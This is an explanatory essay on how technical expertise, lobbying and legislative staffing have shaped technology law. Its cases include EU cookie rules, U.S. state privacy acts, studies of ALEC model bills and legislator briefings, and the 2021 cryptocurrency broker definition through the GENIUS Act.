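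The preamble to the EU's 2009 amendment mentions browser settings as a way to consent to cookies, so legislators already knew that a browser could ask once and pass the answer to every site. In 2017 the Commission proposed making browsers offer this choice, but publishers and advertisers objected, the member governments deleted the provision, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. That November it proposed browser signals again, along with a one-click refusal. Inexperience may explain why the first rule worked badly, but the remedy was well known by 2017, and commercial opposition better explains the delay.

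### The 2018 Facebook hearings

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress over two days because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how the company stayed in business when users did not pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Hatch probably knew the answer, since he had said minutes earlier that free websites extract value from users in some other way, but many people took his question as proof that Congress did not understand Facebook. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who asked about "emailing" on WhatsApp, seems to have understood the product less well.

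Confused questions can still waste a chance to get information. In December 2018, Representative Ted Poe of Texas held up his iPhone and demanded a yes or no answer from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on whether Google would track him as he crossed the room. The answer depended on his apps and settings, and Washington Monthly judged that the muddled question let Pichai escape scrutiny.

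The hearings were a poor guide to the legislation that followed. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had also questioned Zuckerberg, approved a detailed privacy bill 53–2. It would have limited the data companies could collect and given people a restricted right to sue. The bill never reached the floor. California's leaders did not want it to override their state's law, and the chair of the Senate's commerce committee thought its enforcement too weak. By then the main obstacles were these objections, not legislators' poor understanding of how Facebook made money.

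### California's and Virginia's privacy acts

Privacy law in the United States has instead come mostly from the states, beginning with California eleven weeks after the hearings. In 2017, after heavy lobbying, the California legislature shelved a bill to stop internet providers from selling customers' browsing histories without consent. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, then spent more than $3 million to put a stricter measure covering most large businesses on the ballot. Technologists advised him on the text. He offered to withdraw it if legislators passed an acceptable law by June 28, 2018, and they did so unanimously that day, after about a week of drafting. As part of the deal, he gave up a broad right for people to sue. In 2020 voters approved another measure he backed, which strengthened the law.

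Virginia followed with its own privacy law in March 2021. The text resembled a Washington State bill that Microsoft had supported. That bill had failed mainly because legislators disagreed about letting people sue. In November 2021, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and had raised its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. A bill that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce is called a model bill.

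| Provision | California (2018, amended 2020) | Virginia (2021) | Later state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Only after certain data breaches | None | None for general violations |
| Opt-out signals from browsers | Companies must obey them | No duty to obey | About a dozen states, including California, require companies to obey them |
| "Sale" of data | Exchange for money or anything else of value, plus sharing for cross-site advertising | Exchange for money only | Most use the broader definition, but Utah, Iowa and others keep Virginia's |
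| Sensitive data, such as health | People may limit its use | Company must ask first | Most require asking first |

An opt-out signal is a line that the browser sends with each request, telling the site not to sell the user's data. California's attorney general applied both its rule that sites must honor these signals and its broad definition of sale to the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in 2022. Sephora had ignored the signals and let other companies track its customers in return for analytics and advertising services. That exchange would not have been a sale under Virginia's definition, because nobody paid cash for the data. Virginians can separately opt out of targeted advertising, which gives them some of the same protection.

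### Why the weaker model spread

Most later states started from Virginia's structure, and their changes give some idea of what expertise contributed. A legislator has to know that companies often trade data for services to see that Virginia's cash-only definition of sale misses much of the tracking, and has to know what a browser can send to understand opt-out signals. Colorado and Connecticut broadened the definition and added opt-out signals within about a year of Virginia's act, and many states copied them, including Republican-led Texas and Montana. Missing knowledge is therefore a plausible reason for the two gaps in Virginia's act, although Amazon also had an interest in leaving them open.

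Legislators need no technical expertise to understand a right to sue, but no state has included a general one in a comprehensive privacy law. Vermont's legislature passed a limited version in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Companies fear class actions, and many legislators share that concern on principle. Party does not explain why Virginia left the right to sue out of its 2021 law, since Democrats controlled the state's government that year.

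California's record is also hard to explain by knowledge alone. In September 2017 the legislature dropped a narrow privacy bill, and nine months later, with much the same staff, it passed a much broader one. Its members had not become experts in between. Mactaggart's money had made it risky to do nothing, because voters might have passed something stricter. Outside money produced California's strict model as well as Virginia's weak one, and expertise mattered mainly in the drafting. The Virginia case fits the idea of lobbying as a subsidy to legislators with little staff at least as well as the idea that they were deceived.

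### The case for one national rule

Businesses argue that differing state laws are costly. A retailer that sells nationwide must check which states' laws cover it, what each counts as selling data and how customers may object. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that supporters of a national standard counted 22 states with privacy laws at a House hearing in June 2026, where Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce testified that small businesses were struggling. A national law would also protect people in the other 28 states. The small-business argument is weaker than it sounds, because Virginia's act and many of the laws modeled on it exempt companies that handle fewer than 100,000 residents' data, unless they sell much of it.

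The harder question is whether the federal law should replace stricter state laws or only set a minimum. In 2003, Congress replaced stricter state rules on spam e-mail, including California's, with a weaker federal law. Spam increased in the following months, according to Washington Monthly.

The June hearing concerned the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican proposal that would replace the state laws. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that backers described it as an extension of those laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favored companies. The four witnesses came from two business groups, a privacy organization and a law firm, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), and none held a technical job. They could explain what companies and consumers wanted, but members had no engineer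 to ask whether the bill's opt-outs would work.

Congress has passed narrower privacy measures. In 2017 it repealed rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before selling browsing histories, and in 2024 it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. In August 2026 it was considering a rewrite of financial privacy law that would give consumers stronger rights, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). By December 2026 it had still not passed a general consumer privacy law. Experts blamed the midterm elections and other congressional priorities, according to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026).

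## Studies and experiments on legislators since 2014

Since 2014 political scientists have used records of thousands of bills and experiments on sitting legislators to study questions such as how often legislators use drafts written by outsiders, and whether they would do so less if they had more staff. These questions cannot be settled by a single case, such as Amazon's reported drafting of Virginia's privacy law. Hardly any of the studies concern technology law, and most deal with insurance, lawsuits, education or veterans' benefits, so how well their findings apply to technology depends on how similar those subjects are.

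### Bills written by business

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973, brings companies and state legislators together to write model bills. By 2014 it reported about 2,000 legislators as members, most of them Republicans. Legislators paid $50 a year for finished bills, research on request and expert witnesses for hearings. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year. ALEC's policy director acknowledged that outsiders, including companies and lawyers, wrote most of the bills.

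*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) compares a leaked internal list of the ALEC bills that states enacted in 1995 with a national survey from the same year that asked state legislators how they divided their time. The list had 231 entries from 49 states (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year). Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. States enacted more ALEC bills where legislators spent less time on legislation and more on campaigning and helping constituents. The paper's statistical model predicts 14 ALEC laws for the state whose legislators gave policy the smallest share of their time, and about two for the state where they gave it the largest. Conservative states also enacted more.

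He then examined which of 1,236 legislators in ten states had sponsored the bills. Committee leaders usually have staff, so he used committee leadership posts to measure how much help a member had. By his estimate, ALEC drafts made up 17 percent of the bills of members with no leadership post and 7 percent of the bills of members with three or more. The gap was widest among the most conservative members, at 35 percent against 10, and he detected none among the most liberal. Members who lacked staff therefore turned to business drafts mainly when they already liked what business wanted, as Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying predicts.

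Some members seem to have used ALEC's drafts without understanding them. About 36 percent of the sampled legislators who were not Republicans had written or sponsored an ALEC bill. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired the Virginia Progressive Caucus, said in 2013 that some of its members introduced these bills as simply pro-business, without hearing how they might affect workers. "We don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know," he said. This is closer to industry framing than to a subsidy, because these members did not share the drafters' goal.

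The study covers one year and one group, and it shows only a correlation. Committee leaders differ from other members in seniority and ambition as well as in staff. ALEC compiled the list itself, although for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez found nearly all the listed bills in the ten states' records. No group on the left worked the same way on the same scale, so the data cannot show whether thinly staffed legislatures favor business in particular or any group that offers them finished bills.

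He and Konstantin Kashin later covered many more years in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, comparing nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They trained a classifier to find bills that shared the model bills' ideas or wording. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8 percent of the total) and 1,573 enacted ones (about 0.7 percent) from the model bills. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions again used the model bills more.

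The two percentages are nearly equal, so the business drafts passed about as often as other bills, or slightly less often. The group's success was in getting so many of its texts introduced, and ordinary politics seems to have decided whether they passed. This too fits Hall and Deardorff's account.

Wisconsin's 2011 telecommunications deregulation law drew heavily on an ALEC model bill. Other industry drafts would have added government mandates. Companies that sell online teaching, for example, used ALEC to write bills that would require public school students to take online courses. The 0.7 percent is a poor guide to how much technology law comes from industry. It counts only one group's proposals, so it would miss text that a company gives directly to a bill's sponsor, as Amazon reportedly did in Virginia.

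### Legislators from the regulated industry

A legislature would depend less on outside drafts if its members knew the field. But people usually learn how an industry operates by working in it, and they may bring its interests with them.

In 2019 Eric Hansen, Nicholas Carnes and Virginia Gray published a study of state legislators who had worked in insurance. Insurance bills, like much technology regulation, are technical and seldom followed by voters. Using occupational records from 30 states, the researchers found that legislatures with more of these members considered fewer insurance bills and amendments in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Legislatures considered 516 on average. Those where 5 percent of members had worked in insurance considered between 118 and 472 fewer than those with none, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. The smallest estimate was not statistically distinguishable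 from zero.

Legislators from the insurance industry also held 2 to 3 percent of the seats in a typical legislature but were the main sponsors of 6.3 percent of the 3,706 insurance bills from 2011 and 2012. To see whom the bills favored, the researchers read 500 of them and judged whether each would help or hurt insurers' profits. They trained a classifier on 400 of those and tested it on the other 100, where it matched their judgment 73 percent of the time. They then used it to classify the remaining bills.

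Among bills sponsored by legislators with insurance backgrounds, 48.8 percent favored the industry, compared with 41.7 percent of other insurance bills. Controlling for the sponsor's party and district reduced the gap to about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. About half of the bills these legislators sponsored would have burdened the industry, so they did not consistently act on its behalf. Their larger effect may have been on which bills were never introduced. They might have discouraged regulation to protect their former industry, or because they knew that existing rules already covered the problem. Bill counts cannot distinguish between these motives.

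*The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) examined 64 votes on tort law in Congress and state legislatures between 1995 and 2014. Tort law lets people sue those who have injured them, and many lawyers earn their living from such suits. Legislators who were lawyers were less likely than their colleagues to vote for limits on lawsuits and more likely to vote to expand the right to sue, even after controlling for ideology.

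The difference was particularly large among attorneys whom term limits barred from running again. Term limits do not change what a lawyer knows about lawsuits, but they bring the lawyer closer to returning to practice, so this finding suggests that financial interest, rather than expertise, explains the difference. It is not conclusive, because members who no longer face voters are also freer to follow their professional judgment. A cleaner test would compare practicing attorneys with members who also know the law, having earned a law degree, but have never made a living from legal work.

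Pellaton (2024), in *Lawmaking Behind Closed Doors*, found that legislatures give members with relevant careers extra power over their old fields. She studied more than 600 California legislators and 62 committees between 1993 and 2020. A relevant career raised a senator's chance of a seat on the matching committee by 5.5 percentage points, and an Assembly member's by 4. A relevant career predicted committee seats better than district needs or ideology did.

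Pellaton also studied about 8,000 bills from 2011 to 2020. Committee members whose careers matched the committee's field wrote 2.5 times as many bills in that field as other members of the same committee. Their bills started with fewer coauthors but later won larger shares of the vote. Colleagues may have deferred to them for good reason, but she warns that such members could also keep what they know from the rest of the chamber when that suits them. She did not classify the bills as strict or lenient, and none of her eight policy areas was technology.

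### Can knowledge be separated from interest?

Legislators who want to help an industry can be expected to push a law in the direction the industry prefers, and those who understand its products to improve the law's technical fit, whichever direction it takes. The studies of insurers and lawyers measured direction but not fit, so they may understate the value of occupational knowledge.

For technology, a researcher could compare legislators who had been engineers at a university with those who had been engineers at a telephone company. Both groups would understand networks, but only the second would have been paid by firms that the law regulates. Too few such people hold office for this comparison to work. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) counted 22 engineers, 72 scientists and 193 health professionals among 7,523 state legislators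 in March 2025. These groups overlap and together include 231 legislators. Six states had no scientist or engineer in their legislatures.

The lab reported that the total had fallen by a quarter in about six months, but that is doubtful because its own counts for the three groups together fell by only about 8 percent. Either way, most of these legislators are nurses, physicians or other health workers, whose training may help with a bill on gene editing but is of little use for one on encryption.

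Much less evidence exists on how legislators who are scientists or engineers vote than on how many of them there are. The two House members with computing degrees who opposed police access to encrypted data are too few for a statistical comparison. A study of health professionals in state legislatures would be large enough, but it would have the same problem as the study of lawyers, because many health professionals return to work that the state regulates.

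A similar pattern appears when legislators have personal experience of a subject but no financial stake in it. In the lower house of the Southern state Zelizer studied, 25 of the 99 members had served in the military, and they sponsored 30 of the 43 bills on veterans. They knew the subject, cared about it and could win votes with it, and sponsorship records cannot show which of these mattered most.

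### Briefings at random

An experiment can separate the effect of information from the traits of the person who holds it. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports one from that lower house. Zelizer, then an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus, prepared one-page reports on 16 veterans bills. He randomly chose four of the bills for each of 76 legislators and explained them in a private meeting. The other 12 bills served as the comparison.

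Each report covered current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. One bill, for example, concerned a public scholarship that students lost after a set number of credit hours. Courses for future military officers counted toward the limit, so a student who took them could lose two semesters of support. The bill would have excluded those courses, costing the state more than $200,000 a year.

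Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills that Zelizer had not explained to them and 13.5 percent of those he had. After he adjusted for differences among bills and among legislators, the increase was 5 percentage points, or more than 60 percent of the rate for bills he had not explained.

The content of the briefings probably mattered. Zelizer thinks it unlikely that they worked only by alerting members to bills they had never heard of, because every member hears of a bill that reaches the floor. The gain was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for bills that died in committee.

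One bill had a drafting error serious enough to bring powerful lobbyists out against it, and the briefings told members about the error. Among members Zelizer had not briefed on the bill, 78 percent cosponsored it and 93 percent voted for it. Among those he had briefed, the figures were about 62 and 76 percent. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring how technical advice affects a badly written bill. Zelizer briefed only about 19 members on this bill, and he cautions that he singled it out afterward.

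The timing also complicates the result. The sponsor corrected the error after the briefings but before the floor debate, when he asked for cosponsors. The briefed members were reasonably wary of the bill, but their caution did not prevent a bad law, because the flaw they had learned about was already gone. A single early briefing can leave members with outdated information, and technology bills often change as much as this one did between hearing and vote.

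Briefings increased cosponsorship most among legislators who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Legislators who rarely did so hardly responded to a briefing. At the average level of agreement, legislators cosponsored 5.1 percent of the bills without a briefing and 10.7 percent with one, and the gap widened as agreement rose. The information therefore helped legislators act on views they already held, and it pushed the two sides slightly further apart.

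Zelizer's experiment suggests that uninformed legislators tend to hold back. If this is also true for technology, ignorance would mostly delay rules for new fields. But the bills in the experiment offered benefits to a popular group. A briefing on a bill that restricts companies would also have to cover costs and objections, and might turn legislators against the bill.

Legislators in this setting also had unusually little information about veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had no veterans committee. Technology bills attract many lobbyists, so a single page from an intern might add little to what members have already heard. But members who hear conflicting claims from companies and advocates might value a neutral page more.

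### What colleagues and lobbyists add

Most legislators in that state shared office suites, so Zelizer could also test whether information spread between suitemates. He repeated the experiment the next year with 81 legislators and 16 other bills, and combined the results in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019). If unbriefed legislators who shared a suite with a briefed member cosponsored a bill more often than legislators in suites where nobody was briefed, the briefed members must have influenced them, either by talking about the bill or by setting an example.

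A briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points, and having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5 points, nearly 80 percent as much. That percentage is rough because the margins of error are wide, and the true effect of an officemate could be anywhere from near zero to almost 7 points. Cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points among members who had both, more than the two effects added together, seemingly because hearing about a bill twice reassured them.

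Legislators passed information to their officemates almost only on bills that reached the floor. A briefed officemate made a difference of 8.6 points on those bills, compared with 0.3 on bills that died in committee. Members apparently turn to a colleague when they have to vote. If this holds for technology, a legislature would not need to train everyone, because one member who understands a bill could inform several others just before the vote, though a mistaken member could mislead them in the same way. Nobody in these experiments shared an office with a member of the other party, so the information probably stayed within party lines.

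Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members of Congress who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. The colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them became more likely to vote as they did on that committee's issues. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summed this up as legislators taking their cues from whoever is best informed at the time. But a committee seat also brings power to help or block colleagues' bills, which could explain part of the change.

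In the veterans experiment, an outside advocate was less persuasive than a caucus staffer. In the second year, Zelizer's team gave the same reports to the advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports that he met 22 of the 24 members randomly assigned to him, but the meetings did not increase their support. The staffer met 25 of his 29 members, and his briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points.

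The same researchers ran three further experiments, each with about 200 legislators, in a Northeastern state with a full-time legislature. Lobbyists for colleges sent some of the legislators research on student aid or building grants and asked them to endorse the programs on Twitter. The research made no detectable difference, and in the last experiment no legislator in either group tweeted. Tweets are a weak measure of support, because a legislator may support a program without saying so online. The comparison in the first state is more informative, because the advocate and the staffer had the same facts and met members face to face.

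These results support the case for in-house expertise, but they rest on one advocate and one staffer, whose manner or reputation could have affected the outcome. They also fit Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, in which a legislator discounts what an interested party reports. But the advocate had to approach members chosen by lottery, while real lobbyists choose whom to help. ALEC's record and the lobbyists' failure are compatible if outsiders seldom change minds about finished bills but often supply the text to members who already agree.

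None of these briefings concerned technology. In 2021, other researchers emailed state legislators about AI, but they measured interest in the messages, not support for bills.

### When evidence is unwelcome

Briefings also rely on politicians accepting facts that contradict their views. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study of 954 Danish politicians. They showed the politicians user satisfaction figures for two providers of a public service and asked which had done better. Some politicians saw neutral labels for the providers, while others were told that one was public and the other private, a distinction on which Danish parties disagree. Those who were told tended to misread figures that went against their prior opinion of privatization.

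Politicians who saw more evidence relied even more on their prior opinions, although the researchers had expected it to correct the error. The task was part of a survey, where a wrong answer had no consequences, and it concerned an old ideological dispute. Parties have not yet taken positions on many technical questions, such as whether a provider can forge a digital signature. That may be why engineers could persuade members of both parties about internet blocking in 2012, while evidence on a more partisan subject might have failed.

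Discussion across party lines may help more than figures alone. In his third experiment, Zelizer worked with a caucus of first-term members from both parties. Sixteen members put forward 45 bills, and he randomly chose one of each member's bills for that member to present. Only nine members came to the meetings, so he compared the nine bills they discussed with 16 others they had proposed. Discussion increased cosponsorship and votes for a bill, most of all among members of the other party.

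One of the nine bills would have let public buses drive on highway shoulders to avoid traffic. The sponsor explained which roads qualified and cited the safety record of a similar program in another state. Members of the other party had probably not heard these details, because they usually got their information from their own side. But the sponsors were asking for support, so the meetings combined facts with persuasion. Nine bills are too few to show whether discussion changes what becomes law.

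### The loss of shared staff

Legislators can use such help only if somebody has time to prepare it. Legislative service organizations, which the House abolished in 1995, prepared it for groups of members, who paid for them by pooling part of their office budgets. The best known was the Democratic Study Group, whose reports were good enough that Republicans asked for them too. After the abolition, 28 organizations lost their shared staff and offices, though groups of members could continue as informal caucuses without their own employees.

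The effect on laws is as hard to isolate as the effect of closing the Office of Technology Assessment in the same year. A smaller change in Zelizer's Southern state gives some idea of it. The legislature abolished its joint veterans committee in a reorganization prompted by the cost of other committees, so veterans issues are unlikely to have caused the change.

The median member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans bills before the reorganization and 4.7 percent afterward. In the upper house the figure fell from 15.9 to 10.5 percent. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way. Members seem to have become less willing to take positions once nobody was studying the subject for them. But the committee had also recruited support for the bills, so losing its persuasion may have mattered as much as losing its information.

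Members of Congress have also chosen to spend a smaller share of their office budgets on policy work. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) classified the jobs of about 120,000 House aides using payroll records and staff directories. The median office spent 27.1 percent of its budget on staff who worked on legislation in the Congress of 1995 and 1996, and 18.3 percent in 2013 and 2014. The dollar amount barely changed, from about $231,000 to $226,000, although the office budget grew by more than 40 percent.

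The decline in policy staff began when Republicans took control of the House, but the researchers found it in both parties, under majorities of both parties, and within the offices of members who stayed for years. They think close competition for control of the House explains it better than a conservative project to weaken government. Party leaders took over the writing of major bills, so an ordinary member gained less from a policy aide and more from staff who dealt with voters and the press.

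If this explanation is right, a larger budget alone would not bring the policy staff back, because members would spend the money on communications. The figures stop in early 2015 and measure only spending, so they do not show how many of the missing aides understood technology. An office could also have spent less on policy staff but hired more capable people. Still, a member with fewer policy aides is less likely to employ one who specializes in software or biology, and has more reason to accept outside help.

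Committees can also get expertise from outside witnesses. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2022) studied records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witnesses supplied more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations influenced how much committees turned to outsiders and whom they invited. Holding many hearings therefore does not guarantee that a committee becomes well informed.

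No witness at the 2011 hearing on the Stop Online Piracy Act could address the DNSSEC problem, but records of who testified cannot show whether a better witness would have changed the bill.

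## Cryptocurrency laws, from 2021 to 2026

Congress passed a cryptocurrency provision in 2021 without any committee holding a hearing on it. The provision was a few paragraphs in an infrastructure bill of more than 2,000 pages, and its sponsors wanted it to raise money. Outsiders found a mistake in it within days.

### Miners, validators and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that thousands of computers copy and update together, with no bank in charge. The computers group payments into blocks. Each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo every later block.

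The network needs a way to choose who adds the next block. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers called miners try one number after another until the new block's fingerprint meets a strict condition. If each attempt has one chance in a million, a miner needs about a million attempts, but anyone else can check the winning number with one. The winner earns new coins and fees, and mining uses a lot of electricity. Under proof of stake, validators put up coins as a deposit, the network picks one of them to add the block, and a validator who cheats can lose the deposit. Ethereum, the second-largest network, switched to proof of stake in September 2022.

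Owners spend their coins with a private key, a secret number that signs each payment. Some leave the key with an exchange such as Coinbase, which knows their names. Others keep it in a wallet, a program or device that no company controls. A miner who records a payment between two such wallets sees the amount and a string of characters for each party, but knows nothing else about them. Decentralized exchanges also have no company in the middle. Users send coins to a program on the blockchain, which sends back a different kind of coin at a price it calculates.

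### The definition of "broker"

American stockbrokers must tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each customer's name, address and sale proceeds. The 2021 bill extended this duty to cryptocurrency. It would help the IRS collect tax that investors already owed, without adding a new tax. Congress's tax analysts expected it to raise $28 billion over ten years, according to the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter.

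The first draft covered anyone paid to provide a service that made transfers happen, and it expressly included "any decentralized exchange or peer-to-peer marketplace", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) reported. The sponsors soon deleted that reference. The final law covers anyone who, for payment, is "responsible for regularly providing any service effectuating transfers of digital assets" on another person's behalf.

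A cryptocurrency miner arguably fits every part of the infrastructure bill's definition of a broker. Miners earn fees, work around the clock, and complete payments by adding them to the ledger. Validators fit the definition equally well, and perhaps so do companies that sell wallet software, but none of them has customers' names to report. Don Tapscott, who heads a blockchain research institute, made this point in *Defusing the crypto broker bomb in the infrastructure bill* (2021), though he accepted that exchanges like Coinbase could and should comply.

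Rob Portman of Ohio, the Republican who led the drafting, did not intend to cover miners. According to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, his spokesperson said the text did not force non-brokers to report. That reply was circular, because the dispute was over who counted as a broker under the text.

### Why the Senate did not fix it

Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, and Pat Toomey, a Republican from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to exempt everyone who confirms transactions, companies that make wallets, and developers whose software is used by people who are not their customers.

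Portman and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, then proposed a narrower amendment with Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat. At first it exempted wallet sellers and proof-of-work miners but not validators, who know just as little about the people whose payments they confirm. Wyden objected that this gave a "government-sanctioned safe harbor" to the form of the technology that does the most harm to the climate, according to cryptonewz's *Senator Who Wrote Controversial Crypto Tax Rule Proposes Modest Revision* (2021). CoinDesk's *2 Senators Propose Exemptions to Crypto Tax Reporting* (2021) reported that Warner and Sinema revised the amendment twice within two days, and that the final version covered both miners and validators. The first version is the best evidence in the episode that lawmakers misunderstood the technology, although the sponsors may have wanted the smallest possible exemption.

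The Biden administration backed the narrower amendment. According to Roll Call, it stepped in because the other amendment's exemption for software developers would have covered people who build peer-to-peer exchanges. This objection did not depend on any technical mistake, since people who want to hide their gains can trade on a decentralized exchange if nobody behind it has to report.

On August 9 the two sides reached a compromise. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, endorsed it, while Wyden thought it too weak on privacy but better than the bill's existing text (Hawkins and Davison, 2021, *Senators reach a bipartisan deal on controversial crypto requirements*). By then the Senate could change the bill only if every senator agreed. Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, objected when he did not get a vote on $50 billion for military construction (Davison and Hawkins, 2021, *Change to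 controversial crypto provision in infrastructure bill blocked in Senate*). Bernie Sanders of Vermont blocked Shelby's addition, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to pass the cryptocurrency fix without it, and Shelby objected again, according to Blockworks' *Senate Fails to Amend Crypto Tax Provision in Infrastructure Bill*.

The Senate passed the bill the next day, 69–30, with the old definition. Senators had agreed on a correction, but a dispute over military barracks and bases stopped them from making it.

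### The people who pointed it out

The people who explained the error had interests of their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote to Senate leaders with 15 other groups to support the Wyden amendment, arguing that it would spare people who "don't have, and shouldn't have" access to customer information. That they "don't have" access is a technical fact any senator could check, but "shouldn't have" is a position on financial privacy, which the EFF would have held even if miners did know their users' names.

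The companies wanted to avoid the cost of reporting, and they also gained politically. Lummis said that the industry's social media campaign had shown how many people cared about digital assets, and that it had been "a very positive exercise" however the vote turned out. The legislator in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts whatever an interested adviser claims, but would have had little need to do so here, since anyone could confirm that miners have no customer records. The industry's advice about the remedy deserved more caution, because exempting software developers would have done more than correct the error.

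Sen. Ted Cruz argued that senators' ignorance of cryptocurrency was a reason to have no rule. According to *Sen. Cruz Leads Fight to Remove Harmful Regulations on Cryptocurrency*, published by his office, he told the Senate that no more than five of its 100 members could define a cryptocurrency in two sentences, and he proposed deleting the provisions. He also described them inaccurately, referring to "massive taxes" when they imposed none. Deleting them would have freed the large exchanges, which could comply, as well as the miners, who could not.

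### What happened to the rule

The Treasury made the correction that the Senate had missed. On the day the compromise failed, Portman and Warner said on the Senate floor that the provision was not meant for people who were not brokers. In February 2022 the Treasury agreed, in reply to a letter from a bipartisan group of senators. Its officials said they did not intend to cover "ancillary parties" without access to information useful to the IRS, such as people who only validate transactions, sell storage devices or write software. San José State University (2021) has compiled the correspondence. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Treasury Suggests Limiting Definition of Digital Asset Broker*, thought the reply had eased the industry's main worries.

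Legislators also tried to amend the statute. Wyden and Lummis introduced a bill on the day the president signed the infrastructure act. In August 2022, Warner, Portman and three others proposed another, which trade groups praised in a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2022). A draft on the Senate Banking Committee's website would have replaced the disputed phrase with "regularly effectuates". None of these proposals passed, so the original wording is still in the statute, although nearly everyone wanted to change it.

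In 2024 the Treasury issued its rules in two parts. The first required exchanges that hold customers' coins to report sales made on or after January 1, 2025. The second, issued that December, covered businesses that run the websites through which most people use decentralized exchanges. These businesses do not hold coins and often do not ask for users' names, but they could ask, because unlike miners they deal with users directly. In 2025 Congress revoked the second rule with votes from both parties. The rule has no legal force, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The law Congress used also bars the Treasury from issuing a similar rule unless Congress permits it.

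As a result, nobody has to report trades on the decentralized exchanges that the first draft named in 2021. The 2025 revocation is better described as a choice of looser regulation than as another correction like the early ones, which dealt with people who could not comply. The people it covered probably could have complied, though with some burden on themselves and some loss of privacy for their users.

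### FTX and the 2022 bill

In August 2022, Debbie Stabenow of Michigan and John Boozman of Arkansas, the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have put trading in bitcoin and similar coins under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. It would also have required platforms to register and keep customers' money separate from their own.

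The bill's best-known industry supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, one of the largest exchanges. He had testified before Congress and met often with lawmakers and regulators. In October a later draft leaked, and developers of decentralized exchanges protested that it could force them to register even though no company ran their software. They suspected that Bankman-Fried wanted a law FTX could obey but its decentralized rivals could not. The complaint resembled the one about miners in 2021, but this time a cryptocurrency company stood to benefit from rules that fit the technology poorly. Nobody has shown how much of the text he influenced, and the sponsors consulted many others.

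FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. It had been lending its customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The bill he had endorsed would have forbidden this lending, but it never reached a vote. Industry influence can produce a strict rule on paper. In this case the danger came more from the trust he had earned among the people who were supposed to watch him.

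### Three bills the industry wanted

After FTX collapsed, many politicians avoided the cryptocurrency industry, and its companies responded by spending heavily on elections. Fairshake, a political committee funded mainly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. An affiliated committee spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and a cryptocurrency skeptic. Few of the committees' advertisements mentioned cryptocurrency.

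In May 2024 the House voted 279–136 to pass a bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets. The main question was which agency should regulate which coins. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities such as stocks, whose buyers depend on the efforts of a company's managers. The bill would have moved a coin to the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission once the coin's network was decentralized enough, which meant, among other things, that the issuer and its affiliates held less than 20 percent of the coins. The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, warned that this would weaken investor protection. The Senate did not take up the bill.

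The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to stay at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of coins. Federal law had hardly dealt with stablecoins before, so the act made regulation stricter. The industry wanted it anyway, because a federal license would make banks and shops more willing to accept the coins.

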